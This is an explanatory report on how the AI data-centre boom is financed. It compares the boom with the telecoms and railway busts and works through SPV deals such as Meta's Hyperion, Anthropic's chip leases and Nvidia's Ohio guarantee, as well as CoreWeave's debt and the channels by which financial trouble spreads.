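In *off-topic*, a message to a mailing list for network engineers, Odlyzko (2010) traced the claim to an April 1998 US Commerce Department paper. The paper attributed it to UUNET, a large internet provider owned by the telecoms company WorldCom. In a later message, *Re* (2010), Odlyzko explained that UUNET's executives had mostly been talking about the capacity of their own network. A company can double its capacity by spending money, whether or not customers use it, so growth in capacity was poor evidence of demand.

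As with the railways, the forecast was right that traffic would grow. But at one doubling a year, traffic would have taken 11 years to grow as much as the claim implied it would in three.

Builders also underestimated how much traffic each fibre could carry. In 1996 a leading system for sending many colours of light through one fibre carried 16 channels of 2.5 gigabits a second. By 2001 other systems carried 80 channels of 10 gigabits a second, 20 times as much in total. Traffic grew about 32-fold over those five years, so new equipment on existing cables could have handled most of the growth.

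By one widely quoted estimate, only 2.7% of American fibre was in use in 2002. That figure exaggerates the waste, because digging a trench costs far more than putting extra fibres in it. But once a cable was laid, carrying more traffic cost its owner almost nothing, so companies with similar routes had a strong incentive to undercut each other. Wholesale prices on some of the busiest routes fell by more than half in a year.

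### Loans from equipment makers

Listed American telecoms companies raised their yearly capital expenditure from $47 billion in 1995 to $121 billion in 2000. IEEE ComSoc's *Big tech spending on AI data centers and infrastructure* (2025) estimates that the fibre networks alone cost over $100 billion between 1998 and 2000. The new companies had little income, so they relied on bonds, bank loans and share sales.

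They also borrowed from the companies that sold them equipment. In a vendor loan, the supplier lends the customer the money to buy its products. The supplier can report a sale immediately, but it gets paid only if the customer succeeds. By 2000 Lucent, the largest American maker of telecoms equipment, had promised its customers about $8 billion in loans and guarantees.

One of these customers was Winstar, which connected office buildings to the internet by radio. In 1998 Lucent agreed to lend it up to $2 billion. Winstar went bankrupt in April 2001, soon after Lucent refused to lend it more, and another telecoms company, IDT, bought most of its business for about $42.5 million. The courts later ordered Lucent to return a $188 million loan repayment Winstar had made a few months before the bankruptcy. They found that Lucent had pressed Winstar to buy equipment long before Winstar needed it,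 to make Lucent's sales look better.

When customers like Winstar failed, Lucent lost both the money it had lent them and their future orders. Its share price fell from more than $80 in late 1999 to less than $1 in 2002.

### How WorldCom went bankrupt

WorldCom grew by buying other companies, including UUNET and the long-distance carrier MCI. It leased many of the lines it needed from other companies. Expecting rapid growth to continue, it signed long, fixed-price leases with heavy penalties for leaving early. When growth slowed, it had to keep paying for lines it was not using, much as an AI lab would have to pay for unused computing power.

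WorldCom's managers hid the problem by recording some of the payments for leased lines as capital expenditure, which let them spread the cost over many years. A committee of WorldCom's board reported in 2003 that the company had claimed to spend about 42% of its revenue on line costs when the true share was often above 50%. WorldCom disclosed $3.8 billion of false accounting in June 2002, and investigators eventually found about $11 billion.

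WorldCom filed for bankruptcy a month after the disclosure, listing $107 billion of assets and $41 billion of debt. It was the largest bankruptcy in American history at the time. Shareholders lost everything, and most bondholders got back about 36 cents on the dollar. The network kept running throughout. The company left bankruptcy in 2004 as MCI, with most of its debt gone, and Verizon bought it for about $8.5 billion in a deal that closed in 2006.

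WorldCom's fraud made investors' losses larger, though it did not create the spare capacity or the falling prices. In May 2001 the company sold almost $12 billion of bonds to investors who did not know how badly it was doing. The false profits it reported may also have led competitors to believe that they could earn as much.

Global Crossing, which laid cables under the Atlantic and Pacific, went bankrupt in January 2002 with $12.4 billion of debt. It had swapped capacity with other carriers in ways that made its business look better than it was. The US Securities and Exchange Commission later settled with three executives over poor disclosure but did not accuse them of fraud. Debt and falling prices could ruin a telecoms company without fraud on WorldCom's scale.

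### Who ended up with the fibre?

When Global Crossing filed for bankruptcy, two Asian companies offered $750 million for 79% of it, which valued the business at about $950 million after its debts were cleared. By August 2002 they were offering $250 million for 61.5%, which valued it at about $407 million. One of them, Singapore Technologies Telemedia, completed the purchase in 2003. Global Crossing had reported assets of $22.4 billion less than two years earlier.

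Even at this price, the buyer had to wait and put in more cash, as Global Crossing kept losing money for years. In 2011 another fibre company, Level 3, bought Global Crossing for about $3 billion, including its debt.

Having cash or a steady income when other companies needed to sell mattered more to survival than owning a better network. Level 3 had built its own expensive network during the boom, and its share price had collapsed too. But most of its bonds were not due for years, and in July 2002 it raised $500 million from three investors, including Warren Buffett's Berkshire Hathaway, and used its money to buy struggling competitors. Verizon and SBC, the other big buyers, had millions of local telephone customers who paid them every month.

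In July 2002 Michael Powell, chairman of the Federal Communications Commission, told the Senate that the telecoms industry had lost about $2 trillion of market value and 500,000 jobs. The creditors of the bankrupt companies paid for much of the capacity that internet companies and their users got cheaply for years afterwards.

### How large is the AI boom by comparison?

Published comparisons differ widely because they count different things. *Financing the AI boom* (Aldasoro, Doerr and Rees, 2026) finds that AI investment was only half as large as the rise in computer and software investment during the dot-com boom. But its AI figure is for mid-2025 and covers only data centres and chip factories in the United States, while its dot-com figure covers spending by companies in every industry. The next table gives several measures. The table's 2026 figure uses the four largest spenders' October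 plans and assumes an American GDP of about $32 trillion.

| Boom | What the figure covers | Share of GDP |
|---|---|---|
| British railways, 1847 | All railway investment | 6.7% |
| American telecoms, 2000 | Capital expenditure of listed telecoms companies | 1.2% |
| AI, mid-2025 | Data centres and chip factories in the United States | 1% |
| AI, 2026 | Worldwide capital expenditure of the four companies | 2.3% |

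The telecoms figure and the 2026 figure are the closest match, because each counts all the capital expenditure of the leading companies. Both include some spending that would have happened without a boom, so it is better to compare the increases. Telecoms spending rose by about 0.6% of GDP between 1995 and 2000, and spending by the four AI companies rose by about 1.7% of GDP between 2022 and 2026. On this measure the AI boom is about three times as large.

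The four companies' spending in 2024–26 comes to about 4% of a year's GDP, still much less than the 17% that Campbell's figures for the British railway boom add up to for 1846–48. Estimates for American railways vary more. Ahamed (2026), who has written a history of the 1870s boom, puts investment at 2–3% of GDP, while Advisor Perspectives (2025) quotes the analyst Paul Kedrosky's figure of 6% for the late 1800s.

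### How far does the comparison hold?

The biggest difference is how long the assets last. Track and fibre stay useful for decades, so a buyer who got them cheaply could wait for demand. A buyer of a bankrupt company's AI chips will have only a few years before newer chips undercut them, although the buildings and power connections will keep their value for longer. *The AI investment race* (2026), a paper from the Bank for International Settlements, warns that specialised AI hardware could fetch very little if several companies had to sell it at the same time. In its model, competition to win the market leads companies to invest about 1.5 times as much as would be best for society.

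Most telecoms fibre was unused in 2002, whereas AI companies are using their capacity, and rents for AI chips were still rising in November 2026. This is good evidence against a telecoms-style glut today. It is weaker evidence that the investment will pay off, because Britain's railways carried plenty of passengers and still earned less than government bonds.

The revenue AI companies need also looks more plausible than the railway forecasts relative to the size of the economy. By the earlier estimate, the five largest spenders need about $400 billion a year in extra sales to justify their spending on the boom so far. That is about 1.3% of American GDP, compared with more than 10% of British GDP for the railway forecasts, and the AI companies sell to the whole world. However, the amount they need will grow if they keep increasing their spending.

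Extrapolating recent growth is dangerous now for the same reason it was in telecoms. Anthropic's quarterly revenue grew about twelvefold in the year to September 2026, almost exactly one doubling every hundred days. Unlike the later claims about internet traffic, this is measured revenue from paying customers. But the traffic growth of 1995–96 was also real, and companies got into trouble by building as if it would continue.

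Most of today's hyperscalers can also use profits from their older businesses to cover losses on AI, an option the new telecoms companies lacked. This protects the companies from bankruptcy better than it protects their shareholders from losses. Britain's established railways also survived, but expanding reduced the profits of their good lines. AI labs and neoclouds are closer to Global Crossing's position. Anthropic can at least fall back on cash from its share sales, while a company that builds with borrowed money and depends on a few customers cannot.

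## Who lends for AI data centres, and who bears the losses?

Private credit funds, insurers, pension funds and bond investors now supply much of the money for AI data centres. They often lend to a separate company that owns a single project and depends on rent from one tenant. If the tenant stops paying, the project's owners and lowest-ranking lenders lose money first. In the largest deals, though, a technology company such as Meta, Broadcom or Nvidia has promised to cover most of the potential loss.

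### From profits to loans

The hyperscalers used to pay for their data centres out of profits and had much less debt than other American companies. In January 2026 Aldasoro and colleagues at the Bank for International Settlements reported that these companies were turning to borrowing because their investment was outgrowing their spare cash. Much of the new lending is private credit, in which investment funds lend directly to companies and usually keep the loans until the borrower repays them. These funds' outstanding loans to AI-related companies had grown from almost nothing to more than $200 billion, or nearly 8% of all private credit. Aldasoro and colleagues estimated that the total could reach $300–600 billion by 2030.

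Other estimates are larger. *Financing the AI Buildout* (Van Nieuwerburgh, 2026) cites a Morgan Stanley forecast that the hyperscalers' extra computing capacity will cost $2.9 trillion between 2025 and 2028. Outside investors would provide more than half, including about $800 billion of private credit. Morgan Stanley estimated what data centres would need, whereas the Bank's researchers counted loans to AI companies. In August 2026 Nvidia announced plans with six financial firms, including Apollo, BlackRock and Goldman Sachs, to raise more than $500 billion for AI infrastructure over time.

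Private credit funds charged AI companies 6.2 percentage points above the benchmark interest rate, about the same as the 6.1 they charged other borrowers. But share prices implied that AI companies would do far better than others. Aldasoro and colleagues conclude that either lenders are underestimating the risk or shareholders are overestimating future profits.

But both prices could be reasonable. A lender earns the same interest whether a company does fairly well or makes enormous profits, so a small chance of those profits raises the share price without making the loan safer. The two groups of companies also differ, since the average private loan to an AI company was $169 million, which is tiny for a hyperscaler.

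### What a special purpose vehicle does

A special purpose vehicle (SPV) is a company that owns one project and borrows against its income. Suppose a developer with ten data centres wants to build another. If the developer borrows in its own name, the lender has to assess all eleven data centres and, in a bankruptcy, would share their value with the developer's other creditors. If an SPV owns the new data centre and takes out the loan, the lender needs to assess only that building, its lease and the SPV's debts, and the developer's other creditors have no claim on the building or the lease.

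The separation also limits what the lender can recover. If the project fails, the lender can take the building but usually has no claim on the other ten, so it cares a great deal about the tenant. Hyperscalers are good tenants because they have strong credit ratings. OpenAI and Anthropic had no public rating when Van Nieuwerburgh wrote in March 2026, so lenders to their projects often want a stronger company to provide a backstop, a promise to cover part of the loss if the tenant stops paying.

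### How Meta financed Hyperion

Meta began building Hyperion, a data-centre campus in Louisiana, in December 2024. In October 2025 it sold 80% of the project to funds run by the investment firm Blue Owl, for about $2.5 billion. The new joint venture, Beignet, then borrowed $27.3 billion by selling bonds. The project was worth about $30.4 billion, so debt made up 90% of its value and the owners' stake was about $3.1 billion. Meta's own debt ratio, based on the book value of its equity, was 25%.

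Meta will be the only tenant. It has signed five consecutive leases of four years each, running from 2029 to 2049, when the last of the bonds falls due. It can leave part or all of the campus at each renewal. If it does, the part it leaves goes up for sale, and Meta has to make up the difference if the price is below a guaranteed minimum. With a guaranteed value of *G* and a sale price of *S*, Meta owes:

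$$\max(0,\;G-S)$$

Suppose Meta leaves the whole campus in 2033, after the first lease. If Beignet makes equal yearly payments on its debt during the leases, it will still owe about $24 billion. *Data Centers*, a set of lecture slides by Van Nieuwerburgh (2026), explains that the guarantee is large enough to repay the bonds, so suppose the guaranteed value is also $24 billion. If the campus sells for $15 billion, Meta pays the other $9 billion, the bondholders are repaid in full, and Blue Owl's funds get nothing. The bondholders lose money only if Meta can't pay, which is why the rating agency S&P could rate the bonds just one notch below Meta.

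Meta also bears the cost of construction delays and overruns, so it has kept most of the project's risk though it owns only a fifth of the project.

The project has little cash to spare. Van Nieuwerburgh estimates that Beignet will have $1.12 of cash for every $1 of debt payments (cited in Schmedders, 2026, *AI's financial engineering could turn a tech bust into a credit crisis*). If the payments were equal over the 20 years of leases, Beignet would owe about $2.5 billion a year and have about $2.8 billion to cover it. The table shows how a fall in this income would affect the project.

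| Fall in income | Cash per $1 of debt payments | Left for the owners each year |
|---|---|---|
| None | $1.12 | $300 million |
| 5% | $1.06 | $160 million |
| 10% | $1.01 | $20 million |
| 15% | $0.95 | −$120 million |
| 20% | $0.90 | −$260 million |

A 5% fall in income almost halves what the owners receive, and a fall of about 11% leaves them nothing. Such a thin cushion would be reckless for a hotel, whose income changes every week, but it is less worrying here because Beignet's income comes from a lease with Meta, which is very profitable. The lenders rely far more on Meta's promises than on the cushion.

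Hyperion's bonds also avoid the problem that ruined the borrower in the delayed-demand example, who had to repay a loan before the asset earned anything. Beignet repays its debt gradually until 2049 and does not need to refinance if all parties meet their obligations. PREA Quarterly's *Where Are They Now?* (2026) says deals like this one have delayed a "maturity wall", a period when many data-centre loans would have fallen due together.

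### Why most of the obligation stays off Meta's balance sheet

Beignet's bonds paid 6.58%, about 1.2 percentage points more than Van Nieuwerburgh estimates Meta would have paid to borrow directly. The difference adds up to about $5.7 billion of extra interest over the life of the bonds, which Meta pays through higher rent. Some of this was probably avoidable, because the bonds soon rose from 100 to 110 cents per dollar of face value, which lowered their yield to 5.68%. The bond investor Pimco made about $2 billion on its share. If general interest rates had not changed in the meantime, Meta could have saved most of the extra interest by offering a lower rate at the start.

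Van Nieuwerburgh thinks Meta accepted the cost because investors value it as a fast-growing software company and might value it less if it looked like an infrastructure owner with large debts. The extra interest was 0.35% of the roughly $1.64 trillion that Meta's shares were worth in February 2026, so avoiding a fall in the share price of more than 0.35% would have justified it. But the terms of the deal were public, and it is hard to know whether investors would have paid less for Meta's shares if the same obligations had been on its balance sheet. In return for the extra interest, Meta also got the right to leave if its needs change.

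By Van Nieuwerburgh's account, American accounting rules require Meta to count a lease renewal only if it is at least 70% likely, and the guarantee only if Meta will probably have to pay. Suppose there is a 60% chance that Meta renews the first lease at a rent of $2.8 billion a year, and a 40% chance that it leaves and pays the $9 billion shortfall. Its average cost over the next four years is:

$$0.6\times(4\times2.8)+0.4\times9\approx10.3$$

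Meta can expect to pay about $10.3 billion, yet neither obligation appears on its balance sheet. Van Nieuwerburgh calls this a "probability vacuum" and writes that one of the two liabilities is certain to arise. That slightly overstates the case, because Meta could leave and owe nothing if the campus sold for more than the guaranteed value. But Meta is most likely to leave when it has too much computing power, and other companies may not want the campus at that point either.

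Van Nieuwerburgh cites a February 2026 report by the rating agency Moody's, which found that hyperscalers had about $970 billion of lease commitments, of which $660 billion was not on their balance sheets. That $660 billion is almost as much as the four biggest spenders' planned capital expenditure for 2026, though the companies will pay it over many years. A lease normally goes on the balance sheet when the tenant gets the use of the building, so commitments to rent unfinished data centres are left off until then. Companies disclose many of these commitments in the notes to their accounts, but anyone who compares only reported debts may underestimate the obligations of a company that rents.

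### Google's chips for Anthropic

Anthropic needed AI chips and buildings to put them in, and different investors paid for each. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) reports that AI XPV Platform, a special-purpose vehicle (SPV), arranged to borrow $34.5 billion, mostly from funds managed by Apollo and Blackstone and from global banks. The SPV buys more than a gigawatt of Google's AI chips, already installed in racks, and leases them to Anthropic for five years. Anthropic's rent pays the interest and gradually repays the debt.

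The lenders release the money in about 16 stages as the racks arrive, so that the debt doesn't grow much faster than the equipment that secures it. The lenders fall into three groups, known as tranches.

| Tranche | Amount | Interest | Repayment | Broadcom's backstop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | $6.0 billion | 1 percentage point above US government bonds | Before B | Yes |
| A2 | $24.0 billion | 5.75% | Before B | Yes |
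| B | $4.5 billion | 8.5% | After A1 and A2 | No |

Broadcom and Google supply the chips, and Broadcom benefits when customers install more of them. If Anthropic defaults, Broadcom can take over the lease or arrange for someone to buy the racks. Money from a sale goes to the A lenders first. Broadcom then covers what they are still owed, up to a reported limit of $29 billion. The B lenders get whatever the sale brings in beyond the A lenders' $30 billion.

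The next table shows how a default would affect each layer. It assumes that the lenders have paid out the full $34.5 billion, that none of it has been repaid, and that Broadcom chooses a sale.

| Racks sell for | Loss for B lenders | Broadcom pays | Loss for A lenders |
|---|---|---|---|
| $34.5 billion | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing |
| $32 billion | $2.5 billion | Nothing | Nothing |
| $20 billion | $4.5 billion | $10 billion | Nothing |
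| $10 billion | $4.5 billion | $20 billion | Nothing |
| Nothing | $4.5 billion | $29 billion | $1 billion |

The B lenders lose everything if the racks sell for 13% less than the debt. Broadcom bears nearly all the losses beyond that. The A lenders are safe unless the racks are almost worthless or Broadcom can't pay. If Broadcom took over the lease instead of arranging a sale, rent payments would continue and the B lenders might get their money back too.

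A default would probably come later, when the debt was smaller and the chips were older. Suppose the SPV repays $34.5 billion in equal yearly instalments at 6% interest, while the chips lose a third of their value each year, as they might once new ones are easy to buy. After two years the SPV would owe $21.9 billion and the chips would be worth $15.3 billion. If the SPV defaulted then, having repaid all three tranches in proportion, the B lenders would lose the $2.9 billion still due to them and Broadcom would pay $3.7 billion. After that, the gap between the debt and the chips' value would shrink, because the SPV would be repaying the debt faster than the chips lost value.

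But if a slump in demand for AI had caused the default, many other chips might be for sale too. If the chips sold for half the expected price, Broadcom's bill would triple to $11.4 billion. Broadcom has also agreed to accept up to $42 billion of notes from Anthropic as rent for chips, so it could also lose money on those notes if Anthropic defaulted.

### What a backstop is worth

The B lenders get 2.75 percentage points more interest than the A2 lenders because they are repaid last and have no backstop from Broadcom. Without the backstop, the A2 lenders would still be repaid before the B lenders, so they would presumably accept less than the B lenders' 8.5%. Epoch AI therefore treats 2.75 points as an upper limit on how much the backstop lowers the A2 lenders' rate. On $24 billion of debt, that saves at most $660 million a year before repayments. The saving could be larger if Anthropic could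 not have borrowed $34.5 billion at 8.5%, since lenders who will risk $4.5 billion on a young company may not want to risk about eight times as much.

The gap also shows roughly how risky the B lenders thought their loan was. If A2 were perfectly safe and a default cost the B lenders everything, the extra interest would make up for a 2.5% chance of default each year, or about 12% over five years. The lenders probably thought the chance was lower, because they also expect to be paid for taking risk, on top of covering their expected losses.

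Five special-purpose vehicles borrowed about $15.2 billion to build data centres with 1.43 gigawatts of capacity. Fluidstack will rent the data centres and supply the space to Anthropic, and Google has promised to cover part of the loss if Fluidstack stops paying. The debt comes to $10.6 million per megawatt. Van Nieuwerburgh puts the usual construction cost at about $11 million per megawatt, which suggests that the loans cover most of the construction cost.

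Despite Google's promise, Lake Mariner, one of the five projects, borrowed $3.2 billion at a high rate, 7.75%. Google's backstop for each building there starts only when Fluidstack's lease does, so until then the lenders depend on the developer, TeraWulf, to finish the work. Epoch AI suggests the risk of delay helps explain the rate. Hyperion's lenders have more protection during construction because Meta bears the construction risk.

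### When a supplier backs its own customer

Broadcom and Google earn money from the projects they support, and Nvidia does so on a larger scale. In September 2025, for example, it agreed to a $6.3 billion deal to buy, until early 2032, computing capacity that its customer CoreWeave could not sell. Chicago Booth describes this kind of support as one of the least transparent parts of the market. Critics call such deals circular when a supplier's money or promises help create demand for its own products.

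A supplier with high profit margins can gain by backing even a very risky customer. Suppose it sells $10 billion of chips that cost it $4 billion to make, and guarantees the loan the customer took out to buy them. If the customer pays, the supplier makes $6 billion. If the customer fails immediately and the chips sell for $3 billion, the supplier owes the lender $7 billion and has lost $1 billion overall. With a probability *d* of failure, its average profit is:

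$$6(1-d)-1\times d=6-7d$$

This is positive unless the customer has at least an 86% chance of failing. A supplier could therefore offer a backstop without trusting the customer, though the backstop still protects the lender.

But when chips are scarce and someone else would buy them without a guarantee, the supplier gains nothing by offering one and risks $7 billion. Nvidia's willingness to support customers during the 2026 shortage could therefore be a sign of confidence. It could also mean that Nvidia is worried about selling its chips in later years, or about competition from Google's chips.

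### Nvidia's guarantee in Ohio

Nvidia's largest guarantee is for a campus in Pike County, Ohio, where OpenAI plans to rent up to 8 gigawatts of computing capacity for 20 years. SB Energy, owned by the Japanese investor SoftBank, will build and own the campus. In July 2026 reporters learned that Nvidia might guarantee about $250 billion, and its shares fell by about 4.5% during the day. Hong (2026), in *OpenAI data center deal with Nvidia comes in $145 billion lower*, reports that the figure fell to less than $120 billion in mid-August and was $105 billion when the companies signed a few days later.

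The final guarantee covers the first 4.25 gigawatts, and Nvidia has the option to add the other 3.75. If the $250 billion was for the whole campus, a proportional guarantee for the first phase would have been about $133 billion. In that case, most of the cut came from covering less of the site, at least for now, and the rest from guaranteeing less per gigawatt.

Dina (2026), in *Nvidia's $105bn Ohio guarantee covers buildings, not OpenAI*, explains that if OpenAI misses its rent, SB Energy first has to look for another tenant at the same price, and then try to sell the site. Nvidia covers only the remaining shortfall. OpenAI has agreed to repay Nvidia, but that promise will be worth little if OpenAI is bankrupt.

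According to Nvidia's *Securing the Infrastructure of Intelligence*, its guarantee covers "defined portions of lease and power payments" as well as the buildings. This is broader than Dina's conclusion that Nvidia is backing the buildings and not the rent. The guarantee will take effect in stages between 2028 and 2030 as the data centres open, and shrink as OpenAI pays its rent.

In return, Nvidia will be the only supplier of AI chips at the site. It expects each generation of chips installed there to bring in $150–200 billion of revenue. At its recent operating margin of about 60%, that would be $90–120 billion of profit, roughly equal to its maximum possible loss on the guarantee. However, the guarantee doesn't cover the chips, so OpenAI or its partners will have to find the money to pay for them separately.

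Nvidia argues that the deal is not circular, since OpenAI will pay the rent. Newton distinguishes between money from customers and money that moves around within the industry. By that distinction, Nvidia is right if OpenAI pays the rent out of sales. But OpenAI expects a large cash shortfall up to 2030, so investors may have to fund part of the early rent. A guarantee differs from the loans that telecoms suppliers made to their customers, because Nvidia pays nothing unless something goes wrong.

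International Business Times' *Nvidia's AI Financing Guarantees Hit $118 Billion* (2026) reports that the most Nvidia could owe under all its guarantees had risen to $118 billion by late October, from $108.5 billion a quarter earlier. That is about as much as its revenue in the latest quarter. The Ohio guarantee accounts for $105 billion of both totals, so the other guarantees grew from $3.5 billion to about $13 billion. EconoTimes' *Nvidia Had Made No Guarantee Payments as of Oct. 25* (2026) reports that Nvidia had not yet paid anything under the guarantees. This is little evidence about the risk, because the Ohio guarantee had not yet started.

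### Do these deals share the risk or concentrate it?

Supporters argue that these deals give each risk to an investor who can bear it. Pension funds are sensible owners of long-term bonds because they borrow little and can wait 20 years for their money. Most private credit funds also lock up their clients' money for several years, which prevents the withdrawals that force other funds to sell at the worst moment. Suppliers know better than a bank what used chips are worth and who might rent them. Van Nieuwerburgh, who sets out both sides, adds that people who might lose their jobs to AI could partly protect themselves by investing in it, for example through their pensions.

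Supporters also say that developers don't build speculatively, because tenants sign leases first, and that plenty of other companies would take the space if one tenant failed. That was true in the 2026 shortage. But a large lab would be most likely to fail when demand for AI was weak and nobody else needed the space.

Spreading loans among many investors also does little good if all the loans depend on the same source of revenue. Suppose a fund makes five loans of $10 billion, each with a 5% chance of total loss. If the risks are independent, the chance of losing three or more loans is only about 0.1%. If all five borrowers depend on AI revenue and would fail together, the fund has a 5% chance of losing the whole $50 billion. The average loss is $2.5 billion in both cases, so a fund that looks only at averages would not notice the difference.

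Schmedders gives an example of this connection. Meta has a similar joint venture for a campus in El Paso, Texas, and the venture's SPV raised about $12.5 billion. When S&P cut its outlook for Meta to negative, it did the same for both SPVs, although they own buildings in different states.

Backstops can have the same weakness. Nvidia's profits come mainly from AI spending, so it would be short of money just when its customers needed help. Google is a more reliable guarantor because it also earns money from advertising. A backstop is most useful when the guarantor earns its money elsewhere, but the suppliers with the most to gain from offering one usually depend on the business they are supporting.

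Lenders may also become less careful if they plan to sell their loans to someone else. Van Nieuwerburgh cites early evidence from Gete and Mercader (2026) that this is starting to happen with data-centre mortgages, as it did with American home loans before the 2008 crisis. After the crisis, Congress required firms that package loans for investors to keep part of the risk. Hong reports that in July 2026 staff at the US Securities and Exchange Commission concluded that the rule does not apply to some data-centre debt. This makes the money easier to raise but gives lenders one less reason to check the borrower.

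On balance, these deals protect individual lenders well if a single tenant gets into trouble, but much less if demand for AI falls generally, because the tenant and the guarantor would weaken at the same time as the collateral lost value.

### Will lenders provide enough money?

Epoch AI argued in August 2026 that financing was unlikely to be the immediate limit on the growth of frontier labs' computing power. Investors had lent nearly $50 billion for an expansion that Anthropic announced when its revenue was running at less than $9 billion a year, and they arranged much of the lending before that revenue rose sharply in 2026. Broadcom, Apollo and Blackstone plan to use the same financing structure for more than 20 gigawatts of computing capacity by 2028. Epoch AI expects later deals to be cheaper if the first ones go well.

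The deals mostly show that investors will lend on the credit of Broadcom and Google. Only the $4.5 billion B tranche, about 9% of the $50 billion, had no backstop from either company. If 20 gigawatts of chips cost as much per gigawatt as the first deal, they would require up to $690 billion of debt. If Broadcom backed the same proportion of that debt, it could lose about $580 billion, minus whatever the labs had already repaid. Any supplier that promised that much would worry its own investors, as Nvidia found in July.

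Anthropic is also the most favourable example, because its revenue grew quickly. Since its share sale, it has depended less on backing from others. Epoch AI's conclusion is more likely to hold for Anthropic than for OpenAI, which still relies on outside money.

Van Nieuwerburgh lists risks that lenders face after they have paid out the money. Many projects have only one tenant. Electricity and chips may arrive late, and new chips may need more power and cooling than an older building can provide. Lenders have also financed long-lived buildings for a technology that changes every few years. He thinks these risks could endanger the wider financial system under some conditions, but calls it premature to conclude that they already do.

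His list and Epoch AI's forecast are compatible, since easy credit allows companies to take on more of these risks. Some of the risks may also explain why money isn't the first thing to run out. Connecting a data centre to the grid takes four years on average, according to Van Nieuwerburgh. OpenAI expects the first 0.8 of 8 gigawatts in Ohio in 2028, mostly using existing power lines, but the rest will need new power plants and transmission lines.

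Epoch AI described lenders' attitudes in the first half of 2026, but lenders had become more cautious by the autumn. Projects like Hyperion, which have already raised their money and repay it gradually from rent, can survive a period when nobody wants to lend, but a developer that has started building and still needs to borrow the rest cannot wait for lenders to return.

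## How does trouble at one borrower reach the others?

If one AI company looks weak, lenders can charge the others more, lend them less or stop lending, even before any of them defaults. A company that needs new loans can then fail while its customers are still paying. In autumn 2026, CoreWeave's bond yields almost doubled, OpenAI raised less money than it wanted and the prices of some data-centre loans fell. But in early December CoreWeave was still paying its debts, and it could borrow cheaply against a contract with Meta.

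### How a small loss grows

Suppose investors begin to doubt that AI revenue will grow as fast as planned. They ask for higher interest rates, and developers delay the data centres that would no longer be profitable at those rates. Suppliers receive fewer orders and earn less. Fewer companies can borrow to buy used chips or half-finished buildings, so the prices of both fall. Lenders then want more collateral for the next loan, which stops more projects and seems to confirm the original doubts.

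Forced sales speed this up. Suppose a lender lets a company borrow up to 80% of the value of its chips, and the company owes $80 million on chips worth $100 million. If the chips lose 5% of their value, the company has to sell $20 million of them and repay debt to get back to 80%. If the lender also gets nervous and lowers its limit to 70%, the company has to sell $45 million instead, almost half of its chips. Those sales push down the price of every other borrower's chips.

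The American economist John Geanakoplos built his theory in *The Leverage Cycle* (2010) around this change in lenders' limits. When lenders accept small down payments, the most optimistic investors can buy almost everything, and their optimism sets the price. In his main example, scaled up here, an asset pays $20 if two pieces of bad news arrive in a row and $100 otherwise. Lenders will lend no more than the asset is sure to be worth at the next stage.

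| | Before any bad news | After the first piece |
|---|---|---|
| Price | $95 | $69 |
| Largest loan | $69 | $20 |
| Down payment | $26 | $49 |

The price falls by 27%, but an optimist who gives each piece of bad news a 13% chance would lower their estimate of the asset's value by only about 9%, from $98.60 to $89.60. The price falls further because the optimists who borrowed have lost all their money, and the remaining buyers need almost twice the down payment.

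Loans secured on AI chips are partly protected against forced sales. Cape Fear Advisors (2026) examined CoreWeave's loan agreements in *CoreWeave, the Sum of the Deals* and found that the four newest loans follow repayment schedules fixed at signing. Two older ones depend on the cash expected from customer contracts and on the chips' depreciated cost. None of the six forces CoreWeave to sell chips just because their market price has dropped.

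If lenders financed a smaller share of equipment purchases, new orders would fall first. A company with $1 billion of its own can buy $10 billion of equipment if lenders finance 90% of it, but only $4 billion if they finance 75%. One CoreWeave loan already uses both limits, reportedly 90% for equipment that serves Microsoft and 75% for equipment that serves OpenAI.

### Can valuations be reasonable and still collapse?

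Geanakoplos's optimists and pessimists disagree about the asset. But prices can also collapse when everyone agrees about the technology, if its value depends on how much other people invest. Caballero (2026) argues in *Speculative-Growth and the AI “Bubble”* that this may be true of AI.

In the model, investment depends on *q*, the market value of capital divided by the cost of replacing it. If *K* is the amount of capital, δ is the share that wears out each year and ψ measures how strongly investment responds to valuations, capital grows at the rate:

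$$\frac{\dot K}{K}=\psi\ln q-\delta$$

Suppose ψ is 0.5 and 10% of capital wears out each year. If investors value capital at 1.5 times its replacement cost, the capital stock grows by about 10% a year. At 1.22 times it stays constant, and at replacement cost it shrinks by 10% a year.

High valuations can then bring about the conditions that justify them. Companies build more AI, which does work that people used to do, so more income goes to the owners of capital. Owners save a larger share of their income than workers do, and their savings eventually push interest rates down. Lower rates make future profits worth more today, which justifies the high prices investors paid.

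The same economy can also settle in a state with little capital and high interest rates. If investors lose confidence halfway, valuations drop, companies stop building and interest rates never fall far enough to justify the earlier prices. This crash is self-fulfilling and can happen without any bad news about the technology.

Caballero also finds that more productive AI can make the high-investment outcome the only possible one, while higher borrowing costs or faster obsolescence can rule it out. A rise in lenders' rates can therefore remove the outcome investors were counting on, as well as reflect doubt about it. However, Caballero shows only that such an economy is possible, and leaves out explicit risk, including the risk that borrowers default. Caballero also assumes that the owners of AI capital receive the income, which is less certain if rival labs keep cutting prices.

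### CoreWeave's debt

CoreWeave shows how much an AI company can depend on its lenders. Its debt grew from $35.6 billion at the end of June 2026 to $46.9 billion three months later. These are its third-quarter results, as reported by Dina (2026), in *CoreWeave forecast rises as it rules out new unsecured debt for now*:

| | Third quarter of 2025 | Third quarter of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $1.4 billion | $3.66 billion |
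| Interest | $310 million | $846 million |
| Net loss | $110 million | $709 million |

CoreWeave's operating income was only $207 million, about a quarter of its interest. This comparison makes CoreWeave look weaker than it is, because operating income is calculated after depreciation, which uses no cash. But *CoreWeave's $2.1B in Customer Advances Topped Its Operating Cash Flow* (Global Data Center Hub, 2026) reports that customers' advance payments exceeded the company's entire operating cash flow. Without those payments, its operations would apparently have used more cash than they brought in, so CoreWeave was a Ponzi borrower in Minsky's terms.

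The case for lending to CoreWeave rests on its contracts. At the end of September, customers had promised it $132.5 billion of future revenue, up from $104 billion in June. But these contracts come from few customers. Microsoft provided about two thirds of CoreWeave's revenue in 2025, as Schmedders notes, so a large share of its chips could sit idle if Microsoft did not renew. Newer contracts with Meta, OpenAI and others reduce this dependence, but most of the new customers are also exposed to AI.

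Some of the debt also lasts longer than the contracts meant to repay it. In August CoreWeave arranged a $2.6 billion loan for about five years, backed by contracts that average about three (Global Data Center Hub, 2026, *The Contracts Run Three Years. CoreWeave's Newest Debt Runs Five*). If CoreWeave repaid the loan in equal yearly instalments at 8% interest, it would still owe 45% of it, or almost $1.2 billion, when the average contract ended. It would then have to find new customers for three-year-old chips. CoreWeave said the lenders had shown "a willingness to underwrite renewal risk".

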